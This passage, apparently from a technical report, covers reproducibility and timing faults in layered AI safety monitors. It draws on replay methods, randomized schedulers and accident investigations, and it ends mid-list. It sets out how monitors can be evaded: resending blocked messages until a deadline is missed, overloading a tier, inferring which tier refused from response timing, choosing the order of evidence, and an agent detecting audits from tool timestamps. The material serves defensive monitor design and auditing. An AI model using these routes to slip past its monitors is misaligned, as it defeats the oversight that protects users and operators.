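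Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, report on ten large systems at Amazon. One was DynamoDB, which its engineers had stress-tested for long periods and tested with lost, duplicated and reordered messages. Informal proofs had uncovered several more bugs. A model checker then found another three, which appeared only after sequences of up to 35 steps. One of these three could have lost customers' data.

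A model checker checks only what its users describe. Amazon's description dealt with how DynamoDB copies data and keeps track of its servers, but the outage of October 2025 began with a race in the automation of DynamoDB's DNS records. Newcombe and colleagues also had no practical way to predict slowdowns that reinforce themselves. In a safety system with deadlines, for example, slow replies can cause timeouts, the timeouts cause retries, and the retries slow the servers further.

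**Deterministic simulation** runs the real code in a simulated environment. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes how the database's developers run a whole cluster of simulated machines in a single thread. The simulator controls the network, disks and time, so it can repeat any run exactly. The developers run tens of thousands of simulations a night, with frequent simulated failures, and estimate that they have run the equivalent of about a trillion hours of processor time in total. One of their most effective tests stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one, then restores them in a random order.

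The code has to be written to suit the simulator. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes a database whose control code avoids multithreading for this reason. A combiner is a small program, so it should be fairly easy to write this way. The simulator can replace each model with recorded scores and an artificial delay, so a four-second review takes almost no real time.

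These simulations should include late and failed replies. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which Yuan and colleagues traced 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined to the mishandling of nonfatal errors. In the phone question, the late reply led to harm only when the system ignored it.

### Choosing orders at random, with a guarantee

When there are too many orders to try them all, a simulator can pick some at random, but tossing a coin at every step to choose which thread runs next works badly. If a fault appears only when one of two threads takes ten steps before the other takes its first, this method triggers the fault in one run out of 1,024 on average.

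Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, make far fewer random choices. They define the depth d of a bug as the smallest number of ordering conditions that are sufficient to trigger it. Their scheduler then works as follows:

1. It gives each thread a random priority.
2. At every step, it runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.
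3. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to a very low priority.

For a program with at most n threads and k steps, each run finds a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

1 ÷ (n × kᵈ⁻¹)

A bug of depth 1 requires one event to come before another. This is certain if the thread that must come second has the lowest priority, which has a probability of 1/n. Each further condition requires a priority change at the right step, which has a probability of 1/k.

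The email guardrail that ran in parallel with its agent has a fault of depth 1, because the only ordering the fault requires is that the email is sent before the guardrail triggers. With two threads, each run has at least a 1/2 probability of exposing the fault, no matter how fast the guardrail usually is.

The phone question has a fault of depth 2. The deadline must pass before the second classifier's block arrives, and the block must arrive before the end of the answer. Suppose the simulation has three threads and five steps. The timer takes one step, the classifier's reply takes one, and the answer takes three, which can't start until the timer has run out. The bound is

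1 ÷ (3 × 5) = 1/15

At this rate, the team needs 44 runs for a 95% chance of finding the fault, since (14/15)⁴⁴ is just under 0.05. The true probability for each run is higher, because six priority orders and five steps at which to change a priority make 30 combinations, and 9 of them reveal the fault. One of these gives the timer the highest priority, the classifier the next and the answer the lowest. The deadline passes, the block arrives and is ignored, and the whole answer goes out.

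This example has only five possible orders, three of which show the fault, so a team could try them all. The method is more useful with 20 threads and 1,000 steps. The bound for a fault of depth 2 is then 1 in 20,000, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 60,000 runs, which take about a minute if each simulated run takes a millisecond.

Once the team has made late blocks stop the answer, it can rerun the same orders of events and check that none breaks the rule. A block that arrives after the answer ends doesn't break the rule, because nothing more goes out, even though the user has already read everything.

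The guarantee covers only the threads, steps and inputs in the simulation, and it assumes that the scheduler controls everything that can change the order of events. The original method was for threads in one program. *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) extends it to separate machines that exchange messages, which is closer to how most layered monitors run.

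### Storage, privacy and partial records

Privacy is a stronger objection to full records than storage cost, since a service with a million messages a day can cheaply store a few terabytes a year. The records contain what people asked in confidence, and the most closely monitored messages may concern suicide, crime or illness. Chawla and Koul remove secrets and personal data before saving records. This can make full replay inaccurate, because a classifier may score the edited text differently. Decision replay still works because it uses the scores, not the text.

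A team can therefore keep the scores and events for a year but delete the text sooner, for example after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep logs. After that, an investigator could still explain a race condition but could no longer check whether the classifier's score was reasonable. Scores and events linked to an account are often personal data, so they need protection too.

If the system keeps a hash in place of the deleted text, a user who complains can supply the message and prove it is the same one. An ordinary hash protects short messages poorly, because anyone with the records can hash likely questions and look for matches. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this as long as the key is stored separately.

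Another option is to keep the text only for blocked messages and those that scored close to a threshold. This would have missed the second sending of the phone question, because the system allowed it and neither the fast screen's score of 0.40 nor the classifier's 0.80 was close to a threshold. The rule should also cover missed deadlines, errors and disagreements between tiers. The team also needs a random sample of the remaining messages, because it would otherwise have no examples of harmful messages that every tier confidently allowed.

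For the invented service, this might come to 10,000 close cases a day, 2,000 missed deadlines, 1,000 blocks and a random sample of 10,000. At 20 kilobytes each, the text would take 460 megabytes a day, about 2% of what the full records need. The system can't decide which texts to keep until the last tier has replied, so it has to hold every text at least until then.

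## Investigating a verdict that will not repeat

An engineer who learns that the system allowed a harmful message usually begins by sending the message again. If the system blocks it this time, the engineer may decide that nothing is wrong. But the second result shows only that the system can block the message, and it doesn't explain the first. Sending the message may also have changed the system, for example by saving a new verdict or adding a warning to the account. It is safer to work in this order:

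1. Copy the running system's state and its logs.
2. Put the recorded events in order.
3. Run decision replay.
4. If the replay returns the recorded verdict, find out which input to the combination rule was unusual.
5. If the replay returns a different verdict, look for an input that nobody recorded.
6. Run the models many times in the recorded serving context.
7. State the cause and how confident the team is in it.

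### One message and three explanations

Suppose that on Tuesday afternoon a user of the invented system asks how to read a partner's private messages in secret. The system allows the message and the assistant answers. On Wednesday an engineer sends the same text from a test account, and the system blocks it. At least three explanations fit both results:

| Explanation | Event list for Tuesday | Repeated runs of the models |
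|---|---|---|
| The second classifier's block arrived after its deadline | The deadline passes before the classifier's score arrives | The classifier gives a high score every time |
| The second classifier was using an old policy that didn't cover stalking | A low score arrives in time, with an old version number | The score is low under the old policy and high under the new one |
| The fast screen scored the message just below 0.30, so no other tier read it | Nothing calls the second classifier | The fast screen's scores fall on both sides of 0.30 |

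None of these faults would produce an error message, and all three could be gone by Wednesday. The server may be less busy, the policy update may have reached every machine, or the message may be in a smaller batch.

### Copying the system before repairing it

Many repairs destroy evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, and going back to an earlier version removes the faulty one. Before making repairs, the team should copy the decision records, stored texts, saved verdicts, and the policy and model versions on each server. It should also note how far each server's clock is from a reference clock and suspend any scheduled deletion. If harmful answers are still going out, the team has to act at once, but it can often send the traffic elsewhere and leave the affected server running.

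A hospital in Yakima, Washington, lost evidence about an accident with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a patient there whose skin developed red stripes after treatment in December 1985. Slotted trays in the machine could have produced the stripes, but by the time the staff decided that the reaction was abnormal, the trays were gone and nobody could reconstruct their arrangement. AECL wrote that no malfunction could have caused the injury, and the hospital attributed it to "cause unknown". About a year later, the machine gave another patient a massive overdose that left a burn with similar stripes.

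### Putting the events in order

The combiner in the invented system numbers its events, so its list for Tuesday is short and reliable:

```
no.  ms    event
1    0     message arrives
2    10    fast screen v12: 0.2996, allow
           (batch 64, bf16, GPU type B)
3    10    start answer
```

Nothing called the second classifier, so it can't have been late and its policy made no difference. If the list of possible causes is complete, only the close score remains. The team can check that the second classifier wasn't called by looking in its own log, which should contain no request for this message.

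Some investigators have no such list. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals with an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face over several days. The agents' transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators, from two nonprofit research groups, looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They then spaced the steps between two such points evenly:

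estimated time of step k = t₀ + (k ÷ n) × (t₁ − t₀)

Here t₀ and t₁ are the known times and n is the number of steps from one to the other. If an agent saw 14:00 and, 20 steps later, 14:10, the fifth step gets the time 14:02:30. But if the third step was an eight-minute download, the fifth really happened after 14:08.

To test the method, the investigators removed known times one by one and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any, and METR warns that some estimates there may be hours off. A 12-second error is small in an attack that lasted days, but it is 24 times the second classifier's deadline.

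The investigators also traced messages between agents to their writers and readers. This puts some events in order without relying on recorded times, as logical clocks do.

### When the replay returns the recorded verdict

Decision replay of the Tuesday record compares the score of 0.2996 with the threshold of 0.30 and returns an allow, so the combination rule worked as designed. The team then has to examine the rule's input, which was unusual because the score was only 0.0004 below the threshold. On Wednesday the fast screen scored the same text 0.3004, and the second classifier then scored it 0.83 and blocked it.

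A system can also depend heavily on timing without any fault or randomness in its rules. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. At the investigators' request, Uber played back the recorded data, and they built a timeline from it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, includes these events:

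| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | Other | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between these two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
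| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognized an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The software detected her early but never predicted that she would cross. Whenever her label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the system was meant to verify the hazard or the operator to take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that time. When the second was over, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe.

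Under these fixed rules, as the NTSB describes them, the same labels at the same times should lead to the same actions. Running the perception software again might have produced slightly different labels, but the investigators didn't need to rerun it because the car had recorded the originals. However, because of a slight communication delay, they couldn't tell whether the slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

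The software's behavior in the timeline is only part of why the woman died. The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes. A safety monitor could have the same weakness if it adds up suspicion over a conversation but resets to zero whenever the topic label changes.

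### When the replay returns a different verdict

If replaying the Tuesday record had produced a block, something outside the record must have influenced the original decision. The combiner might have used a saved verdict, read the clock directly or run a different version of its code. The team can compare the replay with the record event by event and start investigating at the first difference.

The missing input may be timing. In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a Therac-25 to give a patient 180 rads with an electron beam. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

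Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the Therac-25 but couldn't reproduce the message. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine fatally overdosed a second patient, as it had the first.

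This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the procedure with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say he couldn't reproduce the fault, Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine.

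Leveson and Turner explain why the operator's typing speed mattered. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for changes to the prescription only during the first part of that time. If the operator corrected the prescription and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the screen showed the new setting, but some of the machine's parameters still matched the old one. An engineer who typed slowly would never see the fault, even with the same prescription on the same machine.

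Investigators can also trace an intermittent fault by looking for what else changes when it appears. At the University of Chicago, an older model, the Therac-20, blew fuses up to three times a week when new students began using it, then ran for months without trouble. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students were triggering the same bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. Separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance there. A safety team could similarly sort its unexplained verdicts by server, hour, GPU type and software version to see where they cluster.

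### How many reruns are enough

One normal rerun is weak evidence, because if a missed deadline happens in 2% of calls, a single rerun has a 98% chance of not showing it. The team would need 149 independent reruns under similar load for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The second Yakima accident, in January 1987, involved a much rarer event. The Therac-25's software added 1 to a counter on each pass through a set-up routine and skipped a check on the equipment's position when the counter was zero. The counter could hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

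The machine appeared to work perfectly in AECL's tests. If a press is equally likely to fall on any pass, a tester who presses the button 100 times has a 68% chance of never hitting the fault, and needs 766 presses for a 95% chance of hitting it. AECL found the flaw by examining the software after a week of checking the hardware. Reading the code can be faster than repeating the test because the investigator learns which moment to target.

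Investigators can also make a rare order of events more common. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Early that afternoon, the alarm software in the Ohio control room of the power company FirstEnergy had stopped without warning. Unaware of this, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well and discounted phone calls about problems on their lines. Technicians restarted the main server and saw all its processes running, but the alarms were still frozen.

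The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how GE Energy found the fault in the software it had made. About half a dozen of its employees, working with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, went through roughly a million lines of code. To reproduce the crash in a laboratory, they had to add delays to slow the system while feeding it alarms. About eight weeks after the blackout, they identified a race condition with a window of milliseconds. Two processes could write to the same data at the same time, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

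A GE manager said that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. If failures are equally likely in every hour, the rule of three from the section on measurement gives an upper limit of about one failure per million hours. GE had more than 100 customers for the system. If 100 of them each ran one copy all year, the total would be 876,000 hours, so the record was compatible with almost one failure a year among them.

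A safety team can use the same method on a test copy by delaying the second classifier's replies or the arrival of a new policy. A failure under artificial delay proves only that the fault is possible. The team still needs evidence from the original event, such as a recorded missed deadline, before it can say that the fault caused that verdict.

The team runs the fast screen on the message about the partner's phone in the recorded context, a batch of 64 on GPU type B. The record doesn't include the padding, so the team varies it as live traffic would. Of 200 runs, 62 score below 0.30. In batches of 64 on GPU type A, none of the 200 runs do. When the message runs alone, it scores just above 0.30 every time on both types. The engineer ran Wednesday's test with the message alone on type A, so repeating it would never have shown the fault.

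### Stating the cause

NERC, the North American body responsible for the reliability of the grid, verified in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that each cause it listed had existed before the blackout and was necessary for it. The team can apply the same standard to the example. The fast screen's threshold and the lack of a second look at close scores both existed before Tuesday. To test whether the low score was necessary, the team can change 0.2996 to 0.3004 in the replay. The rule then calls the second classifier. There is no recorded score from that classifier for this message, so the team runs it live, and it returns 0.83, which blocks the message.

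NERC wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", because people had decided how to manage the trees. Blaming a GPU for a verdict that will not repeat is equally unhelpful, because someone decided to let a single score near a threshold determine the verdict.

Investigators can often be more confident in some parts of an explanation than in others. In this case the team can be nearly certain that the fast screen's score kept the message from the other tiers, because the event list and the classifier's log match. It has good evidence that running large batches on GPU type B can produce such a score. It can't confirm which padding the server used on Tuesday. Keeping these points separate helps if the company has to report the incident before the investigation is complete.

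With a poorer record, the team could only give odds. Suppose the system had saved nothing but the verdict, and half of its traffic runs in large batches on type B. The chance of a low score from the fast screen is then 0.5 × 31%, or 15.5%. In the other 84.5% of cases the second classifier gets the message and misses its deadline 2% of the time, which comes to 1.7%, assuming that the answer finishes before the reviewing model can stop it. If the servers' version histories rule out an old policy, the probability that the close score was the cause is

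15.5 ÷ (15.5 + 1.7) ≈ 90%

Calling the verdict "random" explains nothing unless the team has measured how often it changes. Suppose reruns under realistic conditions wrongly allow a message 0.1% of the time, but the live system has allowed it 3 times in 100. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least 3 in 100 at that rate is less than 1 in 6,000, so the reruns must differ from the live system in some way that affects the verdict.

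Calling a failure "intermittent" can also hide its cause. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, investigators blamed an intermittent failure of a safety interlock, and AECL changed the switches. A US Food and Drug Administration official later wrote that the counter fault found at Yakima had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can now determine which software errors, if any, caused the Hamilton accident and two of the others. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information about the software's development survives.

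## Protecting the decision when someone else can influence its timing

Nobody chose the batch in which the fast screen scored the question about a partner's messages at 0.2996. A fault that occurs by chance is a reliability problem, and its average rate shows how much harm to expect. If someone can choose the timing, or keep trying until it is favourable, the same fault is a security problem, and its average rate no longer limits the harm.

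### Why an average rate is not enough

In the invented system, the second classifier misses its deadline in 2% of calls. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts at p = 2% | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
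| 100 | 86.7% |

A team that reports stopping 98% of harmful messages may be right about messages and badly wrong about persistent people.

*LaCache* (2026), a defence for caches that reuse a model's saved answers, compares this formula with a simulation. When about 0.4% of attempts passed a check, both gave a 19% chance that at least one of 50 attempts would pass. The simulation drew every attempt independently, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumption of independence.

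On a real server, missed deadlines cluster. Suppose the 2% average comes from a rate of 20% during the busiest tenth of the day and zero at other times. During the busy period, the chance of at least one missed deadline passes one half at the fourth attempt. The team should therefore estimate p under the worst load that an outsider could cause or wait for.

Averages also mislead when someone can choose the order of the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov found that, for six of the judges they tested, 71% to 86% of the actions not allowed in the standard order were allowed in at least one other order.

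Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice, which *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) includes in its calculations. If each attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, all n go unnoticed with probability uⁿ. If the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each attempt, 35 attempts would all escape notice 2.5% of the time, compared with 70% of the time if the chance is 1%. The team therefore has to count blocked attempts, even though each one looks like a success on its own.

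### Remembering a block

Anyone who can resend a blocked message gets another chance at a favourable result. The system can prevent this by storing each block decision under a hash of the message and returning it when the same message comes back. The chance of getting through then stays at 2%, however often the person resends the message.

The system should not store an allow that resulted from a missed deadline, because no tier made that judgement. It should still store a block that arrives late. In the phone question example, the second classifier's reply at 640 milliseconds came too late to stop that submission, but if stored, it could have stopped every later one.

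Bounite and Iklassov also recommend that a judge whose answers vary should answer a resubmitted request with its first decision. They compute the request's identifier from its content, since a requester who supplied the identifier could make an old request look new.

Small edits change the hash, so the system should standardize the text before hashing it, for example by ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It can also look for messages with a similar meaning, but then a question about how to detect a spyware app may match a blocked request to install one. It is therefore better to send a message with a loose match to the reviewing model than to block it outright.

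Remembering blocks hurts people whom the system blocks by mistake. Suppose 1,000 harmless messages each have a 30% chance of being blocked on each try. The system blocks about 300 of them the first time. If those 300 people try again, about 90 remain blocked, and after a third try about 27. If the system remembers its blocks, all 300 remain blocked. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes the same trade-off for classifiers that alter their outputs to make copying harder. Repeated queries can undo randomness that is fresh for each query. Fixing the random seed for each input prevents this, but the classifier then gets the same inputs wrong every time.

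Letting stored blocks expire helps these people, but daily expiry gives a patient adversary 35 attempts in 35 days. Allowing a single appeal weakens security less. A different tier or a human reviews the message once, and the result replaces the stored block. If that review wrongly clears 1% of harmful messages, the chance that a harmful message gets through rises from 2% to about 3%.

When messages differ too much to match, the system can limit attempts. The invented system suspends an account at four warnings, which limits the chance to 7.8% for a new account. This works only if the system can tell which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no policy that both kept false blocks rare and withstood retries without such links. It suggests reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts, either of which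 makes the service less private or harder to join.

### Keeping a slow tier on time

Anyone who can add to a tier's workload can make it miss more deadlines, including those for other people's messages. If the system fails closed for severe categories, such as biological weapons, a missed deadline doesn't release an answer. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes failing closed for high-risk actions and opening a priority case for auditors. Under its design, lower-risk actions may proceed after a timeout if the system logs and escalates them, and repeated timeouts switch the whole deployment to a degraded mode. The paper demonstrates the design but doesn't measure how well it protects a service under load.

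Failing closed on its own lets an overload block harmless users, so the tier also needs spare capacity. In a simple queue with random arrivals and processing times, the average wait is

W = ρ ÷ (μ × (1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of requests the server can finish per second and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. At 36.5 requests per second, the wait is 47 milliseconds when the server is 63% busy, 364 milliseconds at 93% and 2.7 seconds at 99%. A modest amount of extra work can therefore push a nearly full tier past a 500-millisecond deadline.

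Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, test ways to reserve capacity in a cascade that classifies images. A small model on a device handles the easy images and sends uncertain ones to a larger model on a shared server. Their defence limits how often each user can call the larger model, reserves half of the 64 places in the queue for users who have logged in, and serves those users first. An optional cap limits the total number of anonymous requests. They simulated a flood from many accounts, using processing times measured on real hardware:

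| Defence | Delay for logged-in users | Delay for all legitimate users | Legitimate anonymous requests turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Logged-in users first | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Priority, reserved places and limits per user | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All of these and the total cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The delays are 99th-percentile figures for accepted requests only, so the drop to 85 milliseconds comes partly from the server rejecting half of the legitimate anonymous requests.

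When the server turned a request away, the user received the small model's answer, which lowered the estimated accuracy for legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%. A safety cascade can't safely do the same for severe categories, because relying on the fast screen's answer would mean failing open. It would have to delay or refuse those requests. Nobody has tested this defence on a safety monitor.

A tier also needs a limit on the work that one message can create. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that limiting the input to an expensive stage bounds its work, while limiting its output may not. The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* has both limits, since it reads at most 4,096 tokens and answers with one. A system with an input limit should split longer texts across several calls and count every call towards the sender's quota. If it cut the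 text off instead, no tier would check the rest.

Gu, Gao and colleagues conclude that no defence in their survey gives comprehensive protection, and that researchers never tested many of them for their effect on delay. They also warn that an adversary may target a safety fallback itself to make the system refuse other people.

### Hiding which tier answered

The time a refusal takes can reveal which tier produced it, and so roughly how suspicious the message looked. In the invented system, a refusal after 10 milliseconds comes from the blocklist, one after 210 milliseconds from the second classifier, and one after four seconds from the reviewing model.

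The remedy is to hold the faster refusals until the slowest tier would have answered. Each blocked person then waits about four seconds longer, but the delay takes almost no computation. The refusals must also have the same wording and error code, so users learn less about why the system blocked them.

Hiding the route of allowed messages adds more delay. About 90% of them pass after the fast screen alone, so the system would have to hold back some 900,000 answers a day by at least 200 milliseconds to match the timing of the rest. It could limit this delay to accounts with many recent blocks.

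No published test shows how well padding hides which safety tier acted, but researchers have studied padding for other secrets. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) protects users who share a server that reuses earlier computation, where a fast first token can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. It starts adding delays only after a pattern of suspicious requests, and it draws the target time from the timings of ordinary slow responses. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would make the others arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. The server keeps working at full speed during the delays, and its throughput was up to 1.6 times that of defences that stop users from sharing computation.

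Adding a random delay to each response is easier but weaker. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) notes that random delays average out over repeated requests. If the delays have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the average of 100 delays has a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. Holding each response until the next of several fixed times also leaks some information.

Eavesdroppers can guess the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of its packets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft use a related defence against this, adding random text to streamed responses to disguise their size. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, running on Microsoft's service, the added text reduced a standard score for the eavesdropper's success only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

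Padding also fails whenever a tier takes longer than the padded time. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that a fixed maximum is not enough if the monitored agent can lengthen the check by giving it more to read. The code has to limit how much text the check reads as well.

### Fixing the order of evidence

A requester who assembles the evidence for a judge can choose the order in which the judge reads it. The keyed order described earlier removes that choice, but it requires three model calls and leads to some abstentions. The gate must keep the keys secret and use the same ones every time. Bounite and Iklassov warn that with fresh keys for each submission, a requester could resubmit until some order led to an allow, and the retry formula would apply again.

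As a result, an honest requester can't clear an abstention by resubmitting, so a person has to review it. The keyed order also doesn't protect against a requester who edits the evidence, because each edit produces a new set of orders. Edited evidence needs the same attempt limits as edited messages.

### Does a predictable monitor help an adversary?

Remembered blocks and fixed keys make a system more predictable. The objection is that an adversary can learn a deterministic monitor's answers and rely on them. The comparison below assumes that a monitor wrongly allows 2% of harmful messages and that its mistakes on unrelated texts are independent.

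| Situation | New random result each time | Fixed result for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends one harmful text 35 times | 50.7% chance that it gets through | 2% |
| Someone sends 35 unrelated harmful texts | 50.7% chance that one gets through | 50.7% |
| Someone reuses a text that got through once | 2% chance each time | Certain, until the team fixes it |
| The monitor wrongly blocks a harmless text | A later attempt may succeed | The text stays blocked |

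Determinism helps the defender in the first case and the adversary in the third. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses a fixed rule to disguise an image classifier's scores because repeated queries can overcome noise that changes with each query. The defence offers no protection against someone who sees only the final label, which is all most safety systems show.

Other work supports randomness. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) considers people who change what they submit to get a favourable decision. It identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier is harder to game than the best deterministic one, but notes that regulation may restrict randomised classifiers. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) studies programs that answer questions about a data sample, where each question can depend on earlier answers.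 A questioner can defeat one natural kind of deterministic program in a number of rounds proportional to the sample size, and randomness that the questioner can see doesn't help. Neither paper tested a safety monitor.

For a layered monitor, the fixed result is usually better because the team can reproduce a mistake and correct it for everybody. The remaining problem is text that gets through every time. Secret but recorded randomness can reduce this problem without making retries useful again, if the random choice only adds checks.

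Suppose the system secretly picks 5% of the messages that the fast screen allows and also sends them to the second classifier. If a block from either tier overrides an allow, the extra check can only make the verdict stricter, so each resend gives the system another chance to catch the message. A text that the fast screen always misses, but the second classifier would block, has a better than even chance of being caught within 14 uses, and the system then stores the block. The second classifier has to check about 45,000 more messages a day, 45% more than it handles now. This also produces some extra false alarms, and texts that both tiers miss still get through.

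If a random choice, such as a slightly varying threshold, could make the verdict more lenient, the system should derive it from a secret key and the text, so that resending the text gives the same result. The system should also record the choice so that decision replay can reproduce the verdict.

If a fixed public rule decides which of an AI agent's actions to audit, the agent can predict the audits. Zhu and colleagues instead chose actions randomly using a secret key, which somebody still has to protect. In the monitor they built, an audit took extra time, which the agent could detect from the timestamps on its tools' results. Padding reduced this leak, and making a fresh random choice for every call closed it, because the delay on one call then didn't help the agent predict whether the system would audit the next. The study did not establish that a real language model would exploit the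 timing.

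## Auditing a monitor whose verdicts vary

An auditor checks whether a company's claims about its monitor are true, for example that a certain classifier checks every message or that verdicts rarely change, while an investigator tries to find out why the system gave one particular verdict. Most of the auditor's evidence comes from the company itself, so the auditor has to know how much each kind of evidence proves.

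### Four kinds of evidence

The table lists what an auditor can ask for, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit full replay | The stated models, software and hardware give exactly these scores and this verdict for the recorded input | Whether the verdict was right, and whether the record holds the text the user really sent |
| Exact decision replay | The combination rule gives this verdict for the recorded scores and order of events | Whether the models really gave those scores |
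| Agreement within a stated tolerance | The recorded scores are close to what the claimed model gives | Any change smaller than the tolerance |
| Flip rate with a confidence interval | How often verdicts change on a set of test cases | Why any particular past verdict came out as it did |

Like a decision replay, a full replay has to take the arrival times from the record.

Decision replay doesn't check the scores themselves, so a company that changed a score from 0.80 to 0.20 in its records, and changed the verdict to match, would pass. Signing each record when the decision is made makes later changes detectable. *KNOX* (2026), a design for supervising generative models, signs a record of which judge decided, its input and its output, but leaves the judge's accuracy to be tested separately. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that a commitment, such as a published hash, fixes the text of a run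 but doesn't prove that the claimed model produced it.

If a score lies close to a threshold, it can change by less than the tolerance and still produce a different verdict, which the audit could miss. The auditor should therefore also ask how many recorded scores lie within the tolerance of a threshold.

Auditors can reasonably ask most companies for decision replay on a random sample of decisions, plus a tolerance check on the scores behind them. The replay covers the combination rule and the timing, and the tolerance check covers the models. Neither requires batch-invariant software.

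### When a repeatable verdict is wrong

A monitor can make the same mistake every time. *What Can Be Enforced?* also tested Llama Guard 3 on prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads. The model missed 46% of them and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. Running it on batch-invariant software would make those misses repeatable but not less frequent.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) looked for such mistakes mathematically. It drew box-shaped regions around harmful examples in the internal representations of three toxicity classifiers. In the final step of these classifiers, the score never falls as the input rises, so checking one worst-case point gives the lowest score in the box. Every region tested contained a point the classifier would pass as safe. Such a point may not correspond to any text a person could write, so the result doesn't show how often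 real messages get through.

A repeatable verdict can also depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order of a list. Bounite and Iklassov found that two agents' attack success rates differed by 0.4 points with the tools in one fixed order and by 12.6 points in another. A company could report either comparison, and an auditor who repeated the test with the same order would confirm the result.

The auditor should therefore choose the random seeds and orders, or make the company commit to them before the test. Bounite and Iklassov suggest taking the random key from a public source of random numbers, or publishing its hash in advance and revealing the key with the results. Their attribution test can show whether a claimed improvement is larger than the effect of the seeds and orders.

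### Recomputing a score exactly

Exact recomputation is possible more often than engineers tend to assume. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran ordinary vLLM and another common library with no deterministic settings, and got identical results whenever the conditions were the same. An auditor needs a record of five things:

- the GPU model
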